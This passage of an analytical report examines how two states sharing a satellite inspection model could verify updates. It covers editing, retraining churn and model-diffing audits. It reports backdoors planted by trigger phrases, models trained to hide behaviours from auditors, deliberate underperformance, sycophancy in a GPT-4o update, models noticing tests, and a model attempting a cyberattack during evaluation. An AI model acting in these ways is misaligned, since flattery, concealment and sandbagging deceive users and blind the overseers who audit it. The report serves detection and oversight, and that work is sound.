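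Locality, which is meant to show whether an edit leaves other facts alone, is harder to interpret. CounterFact supplies a reference answer for each test question, and the score is how often that answer is the model's most probable one. A score of 8.8% therefore does not mean that only 8.8% of answers stayed the same, because an unedited model can also miss the reference answer. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured an unedited Llama-3-8B at only 21.7%. The same model scored 89.8% on an easier version, which tests whether the reference answer is more probable than the answer the edit introduced.

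Liu and colleagues do not give a locality score for the unedited Qwen3-8B, so their results do not show how much damage the first 1,000 edits did. The later fall from 11.3% to 8.8% means the model lost a net 22% of the reference answers it was still giving. Llama-3 did better, with a locality of 20.8% after 10,000 edits using a version of AlphaEdit that follows the new rule, compared with 21.6% for SERAC, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged.

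Neither version of the score changes when the model replaces one wrong answer with another. State B would learn more from how often the edited model's answers differ from the approved baseline's on State B's own questions.

### When the guarantee holds

The new rule matches a joint edit only if the parties keep the original weights, since every key and gap comes from those weights. Each target must also stay fixed once the engineers have calculated it. Finally, the edits must change either a single layer or several layers that each have an independent target.

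Standard MEMIT does not meet the last condition because it edits several layers in turn, and changing an early layer alters the keys that reach the later ones. When Liu and colleagues applied their rule to this version of MEMIT with fixed targets, success after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for a joint edit.

Recalculating each new target on the current model raised success to 93.8% on CounterFact and 98.3% on ZsRE, compared with 91.3% and 90.9% for the version that meets all the conditions. It also makes each edit depend on the ones before it. An ordinary developer would probably choose the higher scores, but rival states have a good reason to give up a few points for a model they can rebuild from a list of edits.

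### Other editors that survive long sequences

Two other methods from 2026 also still work after thousands of edits. HiEdit trains a separate network to choose which layers to change for each fact. StableEdit, from *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), rescales each edit using running statistics from all previous edits. The table compares each method's success on ZsRE with AlphaEdit's result from the same paper.

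| Method | Model | Edits | Separate updates | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 10,000 | 90.9% |
| HiEdit | Llama-3-8B | 8,000 | 8,000 | 82.1% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16.2% |
| StableEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20,000 | 200 | 90.6% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20,000 | 200 | 86.1% |

The models and set-ups differ, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. It suggests, though, that the number of separate updates matters more than the number of facts. AlphaEdit worked with 20,000 facts in batches of 100 but failed with 8,000 facts edited one at a time. Two states using an older editor would do less harm to the model by collecting corrections and applying them together.

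ZsRE scores can also overstate how well a method works. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 82.1% for HiEdit on ZsRE but only 31.7% on CounterFact when the new answer had to be the model's most probable one. The unedited Llama models already scored about 37% on the ZsRE questions.

StableEdit has the longest record, with 72.4% success after 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on another dataset. However, its rescaling makes the model harder to audit. Ma and colleagues found that with this kind of rescaling, edits work better when others have come before them, because the statistics have had time to settle. The final model therefore depends on its edit history, and State B would need the complete sequence to check it, including any warm-up edits made before the first approved one.

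### Facts and matters of judgement

ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and the new rule attach each edit to a named subject. HiEdit and StableEdit don't need one, but they still need a specific question with a definite new answer. In a shared model that answers questions in text, suitable facts might include the official name of a base, the date a treaty limit takes effect, or the declared purpose of a building. Methods that rely on the subject's name have more difficulty with several facts about one subject, because the keys are similar and the edits can interfere with each other. Liu and colleagues add that edited models often fail to use a new fact in further reasoning. If an edit identifies a building as a missile store, the parties should also test whether the model's count of missile stores goes up.

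For facts like these, the states might not need to change the weights. IKE, a method that places worked examples of the new fact in the prompt, had 100% success and 51.2% on reworded questions after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3. It took about four times as long per edit as the new rule and needed more memory, but the approved baseline's hash stays the same and both states can read exactly what the model receives.

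The experiments here all changed individual facts, so they provide no evidence that editing can reliably change a model's policies on matters of judgement, which can't be reduced to one question with one new answer. Such policies include how much of a launcher must be visible before the model reports one, how sure it should be before raising an alert, and what it should do when radar and optical images conflict.

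State A's original correction also requires training. An edit could record what one known building is, but engineers have to train the model on examples before it can recognise others of the same type.

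## Evidence from retrained models and successive releases

State A's engineers could also add the facility images to the original training data and train a new model from scratch. State B would then have one training recipe and one complete list of data to check, with no adapters or edits from earlier small updates to untangle. If the states later discovered mislabelled images, they could delete them from the list and retrain without working out which later updates depended on them. The old launcher images would also stay in the training data, which would remove the main cause of forgetting.

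Chance affects every training run, so the same recipe does not always produce the same behaviour. The data can also carry an old model's faults into a new one. The case for full retraining would be very strong if a recipe's results were always the same, because State B could approve the recipe and test very little.

### Retraining with nothing changed

In full retraining, the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data normally end with different weights. The two models' predictions can then disagree, and engineers call the rate of disagreement predictive churn. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) notes that churn between retrained models can be high even when their accuracy is similar.

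Accuracy alone is a poor guide to churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models that are right 90% and 91% of the time. If the second keeps all the first model's right answers and corrects a few of its errors, they may differ on only 1% of cases. If each model is right wherever the other is wrong, they differ on 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, so 19% is the maximum for these models.

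D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured the effect in image classifiers, which are closer to the inspection model than language models are. They trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but pairs of models disagreed on an average of 16.0% of the test images.

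ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and retraining would probably change fewer verdicts in a model that chooses between a few labels. Still, 20 small updates that each changed 0.5% of verdicts could alter at most 10% of them, while a single ImageNet retraining with no intended change altered 16%. Changes on that scale would also help State A hide the loss of 20 launcher verdicts, because 20 would not stand out among 160 chance changes in every 1,000 verdicts.

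The models differed more on unfamiliar images. On ObjectNet, whose photographs were collected differently, accuracy fell to 25.9% and pairs of models disagreed on 50.9% of images. On heavily pixelated ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation in accuracy rose to 2.4 points. D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training data equally well and the seed determines which one training produces. An ordinary test set can't distinguish these models if they differ mainly on images it doesn't contain.

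D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal scans. They fine-tuned it ten times, varying only the random starting values. The ten versions' performance differed more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. If the two states bought images from a new radar satellite, they could face this problem with a model that had passed every earlier test.

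The retinal experiment varied only the fine-tuning, so small updates are also subject to chance. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that the seed changed the overall scores and individual predictions of fine-tuned language models. Small updates have the advantage of starting from the same model. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned one large pretrained classifier 30 times, the average disagreement was only 6.4%. That classifier was also more accurate than ResNet-50 and was trained on far more data, so the shared starting point may explain only part of the difference.

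In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained language models with up to 1 billion weights from scratch on the same data. They found that each new model's safeguards failed on noticeably different prompts, even when they reused the random seed, while separately fine-tuned copies of one base model failed on nearly the same prompts.

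Some evidence points to more stability. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was highly consistent across random seeds, apart from some outlier runs. This is compatible with the ImageNet results, where runs had almost the same average accuracy but differed in individual answers.

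For many commercial uses, a stable average is enough. But *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that churn can needlessly disrupt systems built around the first model, and that it raises concern about arbitrary decisions in high-stakes settings. A state accused of hiding a launcher could fairly object if an equally accurate model, trained on the same images with another seed, identified only a lorry. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that stress test results apply to the trained model that was tested, not to the recipe behind it. State B would therefore have to test each retrained model as a new one, even if it had already approved the entire recipe.

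### Better on average, worse on old cases

A new release usually changes the data or design as well as the seed, and usually scores higher. It can still fail on cases the old model got right, and engineers call these failures negative flips.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, a study from Apple, measured these flips between several pairs of language models. One pair was Llama 1 and Llama 2, in versions with 7 billion weights. Llama 2 had more training data and could handle longer texts. The researchers trained an adapter for each model in the same way and tested both on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all answers went from right to wrong. For every 10,000 questions, that means:

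| | Llama 2 right | Llama 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 right | 6,247 | 1,027 |
| Llama 1 wrong | 1,044 | 1,682 |

The new model correctly answered 1,044 questions that the old model got wrong, but it missed 1,027 that the old model got right, for a net gain of 17. Those losses were about one in seven of the old model's right answers, but the two accuracy figures don't show them because they are nearly equal.

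Even on the 1,682 questions that both models got wrong, the new model may give a different wrong answer. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that this matters because users learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. Inspectors who know that the approved baseline misclassifies a certain kind of fuel tank as a missile canister can allow for that error, but they would have to find a new one before they could do the same.

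More recent releases show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model got 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model had answered correctly wrong (29.3%). Those 365 questions are 12.2% of the full set, which is the measure used in the Apple study.

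Some of those losses were probably lucky guesses that the new model did not repeat. The old model was right only 41.5% of the time, and both models had to choose an option without working through the problem first. On GSM8K, where the models worked out their answers and had no options to guess from, the same update lost only 2.6% of the old model's right answers. A satellite model that is right 95% of the time would probably lose far fewer than 29% of its right answers in an update, but the states would have to measure the loss.

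Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip, using the new model's confidence, the KL divergence between the two versions and several other signals. No signal was best for every task and update. They then sent the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. This produced a clear gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of three trials, because going back to the old model also gives up some of the new one's improvements. Two states with a few thousand images to classify could more simply run both models on every image and have people look at each disagreement.

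Developers can also train a new model to stay closer to the old one, as Echterhoff and colleagues did by further training the new model's adapter. Where the model being trained already predicted the right token, training pulled its probabilities towards the new model's, and elsewhere towards the old model's. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.27% to 6.10% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. The higher accuracy may explain part of the reduction, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors of every kind. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such case flips rose slightly.

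Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method might also pass on the old model's biases, a possibility they did not test. That would undermine one of the two states' main reasons for retraining, which is to correct the baseline's mistakes. A new model trained to imitate the baseline could learn its mistakes about launchers along with its correct verdicts.

### How goblins got into GPT-5.5

A new model can inherit unwanted habits from an older one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces one such habit through several releases.

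After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

The increase after GPT-5.4 was bigger, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere.

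The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used a reward signal in reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style, and had unknowingly rewarded creature words such as "goblin" as well. When its staff compared answers to the same task with and without these words, the signal tended to score the answers with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

The reward applied only to training samples with the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased in those samples, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI describes a loop that could then strengthen the habit. Training rewards a playful style, and some rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers for supervised training, which makes the tic more common still. A search of the supervised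 data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins dropped. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but training of GPT-5.5 had already begun. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that suppressed these mentions.

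New training therefore does not remove drift if its data come from the old model. The case doesn't show how much drift passes through the data alone, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI also does not say whether it trained GPT-5.5 from random weights or built it on an earlier model.

The two states could create a similar loop without reinforcement learning. Labelling a large image collection by hand is expensive, so State A might use the approved baseline to label the new images and then train the next model on the results. The baseline labels the new storage facility as a warehouse, and the retrained model would learn to do the same. To prevent this, the complete data list would have to record which labels came from a model, and from which version.

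### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could search for the goblin habit because it consisted of particular words. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data with no visible sign of it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers, and train a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

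Harmful traits can pass in the same way. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work in which students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's number sequences. In their own experiments, they kept the same misaligned teacher but varied the data it used to train the student, including maths problems. The data affected how much misalignment passed to the student, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks showed the most misalignment. Choosing harmless data could therefore weaken the transfer without changing where the harm appears.

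Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it depended heavily on the adapter's rank. The model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it named them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt. When the researchers left the prompt out of the test, the rank-32 model named wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

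The misalignment results don't contradict this, because Askin and colleagues also trained with LoRA. In both sets of experiments the student started from the same model as the teacher, whereas full retraining starts from random weights. Subliminal learning is therefore better evidence of a risk in adapters than in full retraining. Capping the adapter's rank would not reliably prevent it, since a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. A hidden channel isn't needed to explain the goblin case, because the words were visible in the training data.

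Neither team tested image classifiers, so the size of the risk for the inspection model is unknown.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Retraining can also combine many changes that each look good on their own. This happened with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI made such updates by taking a pretrained base model, training it on ideal answers and then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals, rather than simply patching the previous version. Its teams often tested many small adjustments to this process separately, then combined them in one new model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

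Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Their approval is weak evidence against sycophancy, because people tend to like being agreed with. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to these impressions and launched the model.

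The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

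OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It has since said that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and that behaviour problems would be grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good.

The case shows that the two states cannot rely on approving each change to a training recipe separately. They would have to test the finished model, just as they would have to test two approved adapters together. They would also need a rule for handling doubts like those of OpenAI's testers. Letting either state block an update because it seems wrong would take such doubts seriously, but a state that benefits from the current model's mistakes could then block updates that fix them. As a compromise, a doubt could delay an update for a fixed time while both states look for examples of the suspected problem.

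OpenAI could undo the damage within days because it still had the previous version. Two states that retrain their model would need to keep the old model's file, along with the hardware and software to run it.

### Eight releases compared

OpenAI's two accounts cover only its own models. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared older and newer models from four developers. They gave all eight models the same 726 prompts, which 26 specialists had written to provoke harmful answers. Half included images. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

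| Older model | Newer model | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different figures for the older models, including less than 7% for GPT-4o and less than 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The increases for GPT and Claude appear in both sets of figures, but the small improvement for Qwen appears only in the appendix. The groups of people who rated the two generations also overlapped only partly.

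The overall figures hide changes in opposite directions. According to the appendix, attacks with images succeeded 9% of the time against GPT-4o and 27% against GPT-5, while the rate for text-only attacks fell from 30% to 26%. A state that had tested only text would have concluded that GPT-5 was safer.

Ford and colleagues could see the models' answers but not how the developers had trained them, so they cannot say what caused the changes. The newer GPT and Claude models refused fewer requests outright, which could reflect a decision to make them more helpful. Such comparisons show that behaviour drifts between releases, sometimes for the worse, but not whether small updates or full retraining cause more drift, because the developers changed the data, the design and the training methods together. To find out, researchers would have to make the same correction to one approved model by both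 methods, repeat each method with several seeds, and compare the results with the approved baseline.

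## Tests of whether reviewers can tell what an update changed

In the most direct comparison so far, a reviewer working from the weights found most of the backdoors in fully fine-tuned models and none of those in adapters. State B might expect adapters to be easier to review because they contain far fewer numbers. A rank-16 adapter for one large matrix holds 131,072, while a retrained model has billions of new ones.

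### Why a short list of numbers is hard to read

The numbers in an adapter file have no fixed meaning, because the adapter's effect depends only on the product of its two matrices, B and A. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A, for example, leaves the effect unchanged. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) point out in *W2T* that every adapter can be written in infinitely many ways like this. Two files can therefore hold the same update without having any number in common.

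Han and colleagues remove the ambiguity by converting each adapter to a standard form based on its singular values. They then train a separate network to predict an adapter's attributes and performance from that form, and it does so well for both language and image models without running them. But the network must be trained on a large collection of adapters, and two states sharing a satellite model would probably have only a handful.

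The adapter's effect also varies with the input. According to *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), the changes it causes in the model's activations may span many more directions than the adapter's rank. Reviewers therefore need model diffing, which compares the internals or outputs of two versions of a model to find out what changed.

### Reviewing an update against a brief

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studies a situation close to State B's. A team that trusts a base model receives an update from a supplier and a brief stating what the update should change. The team must decide whether the update does anything else that affects security.

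Bulut trained 1,520 updates that teach Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, to write code that makes web requests. Some of the updates contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a secret trigger. The trigger was a phrase such as "the Beech trial", which made the model write code that contacts an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

A script summarised each update on one page by subtracting the base model's weights from the updated model's and listing the tokens that the difference affected most. For comparison, another script produced a page by running both models on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers and listing the tokens that the update had made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then read one of the two pages with the brief and gave a verdict.

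| Type of update | Backdoors found from weights | Backdoors found from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

False alarms were rare. The reviewer wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean full fine-tunes and none of 48 clean adapters when it examined the weights. When it examined the outputs, it wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean full fine-tunes and 1 of 48 clean adapters.

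The zero for adapters may reflect where they were placed rather than their low rank. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, which combine information from different words. The more informative half of the weight summary examined a last-layer component that those adapters did not change, so an adapter placed there might have been readable. But *From LoRA to Language* (2026) reports a different problem with adapters trained to play a text game. Most of the game's command words ranked first somewhere in every adapter, so a word's high ranking was not specific evidence of what an adapter had learned.

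Even for full fine-tuning, the reviewer's success depended on the kind of backdoor. Working from the weights, it found 14 of 16 redirections to an address Bulut had not used when designing the summary, 6 of 15 backdoors that sent an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed a single character. It also found fewer when poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the training data. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method, as State A would.

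The output comparison is the more useful result for State B, partly because it also applies to an image classifier. The backdoor slightly raised the probability of the wrong address even without its trigger. Similarly, an update trained to overlook launchers beside a certain arrangement of vehicles might lower the launcher probability on ordinary images from 99% to 90%. No verdict would change, but State B could see the drop by comparing the two versions' probabilities.

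### Traces in the model's activations

A reviewer may also want to work out what an update was for without being told. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that narrow training can leave signs of its subject matter even when the model is processing unrelated text.

The researchers ran the original and trained models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the first five tokens. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the differences at each position. To translate the averages into words, they inserted an average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and checked which word it produced. They also steered the trained model by adding a scaled-up average to its activations while it wrote. When they asked a model trained on risky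 financial advice for a joke about a barista and a physicist, steering made it write about high-growth stocks.

To measure how much this helps, Minder and colleagues gave the activation results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask the two models up to five questions. The agent had to work out the purpose of the training in 33 test models, including some trained on false facts, bad advice or a word-guessing game. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation results. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description in 30%, compared with 1% for the other agent.

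Those figures probably overstate what State B could achieve. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting to training examples that all shared the same subject. When they added one sample of ordinary text for every ten training documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the mark for identifying the broad subject. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left few or no traces. Models for images and text that had been adapted to one field fell in between.

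They warn that narrowly trained test models are therefore unrealistically easy to interpret. State A might mix old launcher and silo images into its training data to prevent forgetting. State B would want that, but it could also make the update's purpose harder to detect. Full retraining mixes the new images with the entire original collection, so they may leave even fainter traces, although nobody has tested that directly.

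### Differences in next-word probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for the same kind of trace in the models' outputs. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For a token v after a piece of text x, the method calculates

Δ(v, x) = score in the new model − score in the old model

A typical run uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. Training a model on documents about baking may raise the score of "cake" even in texts about something else.

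This method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every ratio of ordinary text mixed into the test models' training data. An agent given those tokens also did better than one given the activation results. Diluting the data therefore weakens the traces but does not always remove them.

Kocher and colleagues also tested Diff Mining on a harder case, a 70-billion-weight Llama model that earlier researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then to hide them. In the original contest, at least one team of human auditors failed to uncover the model's hidden objective after tens of hours of work. A single run of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish.

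The researchers already had a list of the beliefs and matched the tokens to it. A reviewer without the list would see "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, and would still have to work out what the model believed about them. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the models read Spanish or multilingual text. State B could likewise miss a change that affects only snow-covered bases if it compared the models only on summer images.

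The method needs only the scores, so it can compare models with different weights or designs, as long as they use the same tokens. State B could therefore apply it to a fully retrained model, but random differences between training runs would make a deliberate change harder to pick out.

Reviewers can also compare such models with a crosscoder, a separate network that learns one set of features to describe the activations of both models. They can then look for features that only one model uses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model. For small updates, however, a standard crosscoder tends to use its limited capacity on what the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the network for the differences and reports that this reliably captures narrow changes.

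### Training a model to describe its own change

Reviewers must still interpret words and features. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to make the changed model describe its own change in plain language. They made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which gave a model a hidden topic that it mentioned only after a secret code. They then trained one more adapter, the describer, on 4,660 of these. When engineers add the describer to a changed model and ask what topic it was trained on, the model should answer correctly.

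The describer scored 4.76 out of 5 on the 100 adapters held back for testing with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. Asking the changed model directly scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The describer also worked when the secret code was an invisible character, though its training included no such codes.

Goel and colleagues tested the same describer on other kinds of update. Its scores stayed high on adapters of higher rank. On full fine-tunes, it did well with Gemma3-4B but noticeably worse with Qwen3-4B. In Bulut's study, by contrast, the reviewer could read only the full fine-tunes. Each method worked best on the type of change it was designed for, so neither study shows that adapters or full fine-tunes are easier to read in general.

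The describer was no use on a different kind of content. Goel and colleagues trained another one to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and swapped the two:

| Describer trained on | Score on hidden topics | Score on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |

State B would have to guess what kind of change State A might hide, then make thousands of examples of it. That is feasible for a few obvious suspicions, such as a model that overlooks launchers, but State B would probably miss a kind of change it had not thought of.

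### Audits that start without a suspicion

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditors who did not know what to look for. The researchers made 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They implanted each behaviour with a rank-64 adapter, trained a second adapter to keep the model from admitting to it, and merged the two.

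The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for reading the model's internals generally helped less, and some made the auditor worse.

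Audit success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted a behaviour. When they trained the model on documents describing its behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits. When they used example conversations, the tool helped much less, and the stronger form of concealment training removed most of the benefit. An opponent would presumably choose the version hardest to audit. Kocher and colleagues describe another contest, in which auditors had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

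State B would have two advantages that this auditor lacked, the approved baseline and a statement of what the update is for. None of the AuditBench tools compared a model with its earlier version. A stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably also do better. All 56 models used adapters, so the benchmark cannot show whether full fine-tuning would have been easier to audit.

State B could also train the suspect model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes briefly training 3–25% of a model's weights on a behaviour the auditor suspects. The method distinguished models with a hidden behaviour from otherwise identical controls, and the auditor did not have to know which prompt triggers the behaviour. It was also tried on seven AuditBench models. State B would need a copy of the weights that it can alter, which the states'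 agreement might not allow.

### Measuring drift in a model's dispositions

Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, measures how much a model's dispositions (its stable tendencies to act in certain ways) have changed between two versions. It covers three dispositions: turning down resources or powers that a task does not require, accepting being stopped or modified, and refusing harmful requests. Another language model classifies each answer, and the instrument compares how often the two versions answer acceptably.

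Kaplan measured the false-alarm rate by having each version answer every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers, which should differ only by chance. The test wrongly indicated a change in 2 of 40 cases for extra resources, 1 of 40 for accepting modification and none of 40 for harmful requests. These results are consistent with the roughly 5% the method allows.

Even with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, State B would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if it tested 20 harmless updates for one disposition. Repeating each failed test with new questions, and rejecting only updates that fail twice, would reduce that chance to about 5%. But if a single test catches a real change 80% of the time, requiring two failures would catch it only 64% of the time.

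At best, the instrument could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points 80% of the time. In models whose answers varied more, the smallest shift it could detect at that rate was between 6.5 and 11 points. For harmful requests, with only 35 questions, it was 11–23 points. Most of the noise came from the tested models and very little from the classifier, so State B would gain more from extra questions than from a better classifier.

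Averaging scores across different dispositions can hide a change. In a preliminary run that measured seven dispositions, training on harmful advice moved the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for turning down extra resources fell by about 18 points. An alarm based only on the model's activations would often go off for a harmless update, because training on entirely correct advice moved the activation reading for power-seeking about twice as far as then adding harmful advice did.

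### Models that suspect a test

Models can often detect when they are being tested, so a behavioural test may not show how a model behaves in service. In Kaplan's experiments, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning mentioned being tested for 11–15% of the questions, both before and after training on medical advice. The figure was 75% when the prompt also contained 100 examples of harmful advice.

Monitoring the model in service could reveal a difference, but that is getting harder too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

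A model's mention of a test does not prove that it changed its behaviour. In Kaplan's tests, the questions that looked most like a test showed no more or less drift than the others. But that drift came from ordinary training, and Kaplan did not test a model that hides a change on purpose.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't excuse bad behaviour either. During a UK government evaluation in July 2026, the AI model Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) notes that some models say they are in a simulation even when in real use. It recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence that the model has no fault.

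Even an image classifier, which produces no written reasoning, can respond to features that distinguish test images from live ones. If State B took its test images from an archive that compressed them differently from live images, State A could train the model to detect launchers only in images with the archive's compression. State B should therefore take its test images from the satellites in current use, process them in the same way as live images, and mix them with live images so that nothing marks them as a test.

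### What an inspection can rule out

Once State B has the files, it can be certain of some facts about an update. A matching hash proves that the baseline is unchanged, and simple arithmetic shows which matrices an adapter alters, its rank and its norm. A well-designed behavioural test can also rule out changes above a certain size, but only for the questions and settings tested. Kaplan could say that, with reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the control at turning down extra resources, but the change showed clearly once reasoning was off.

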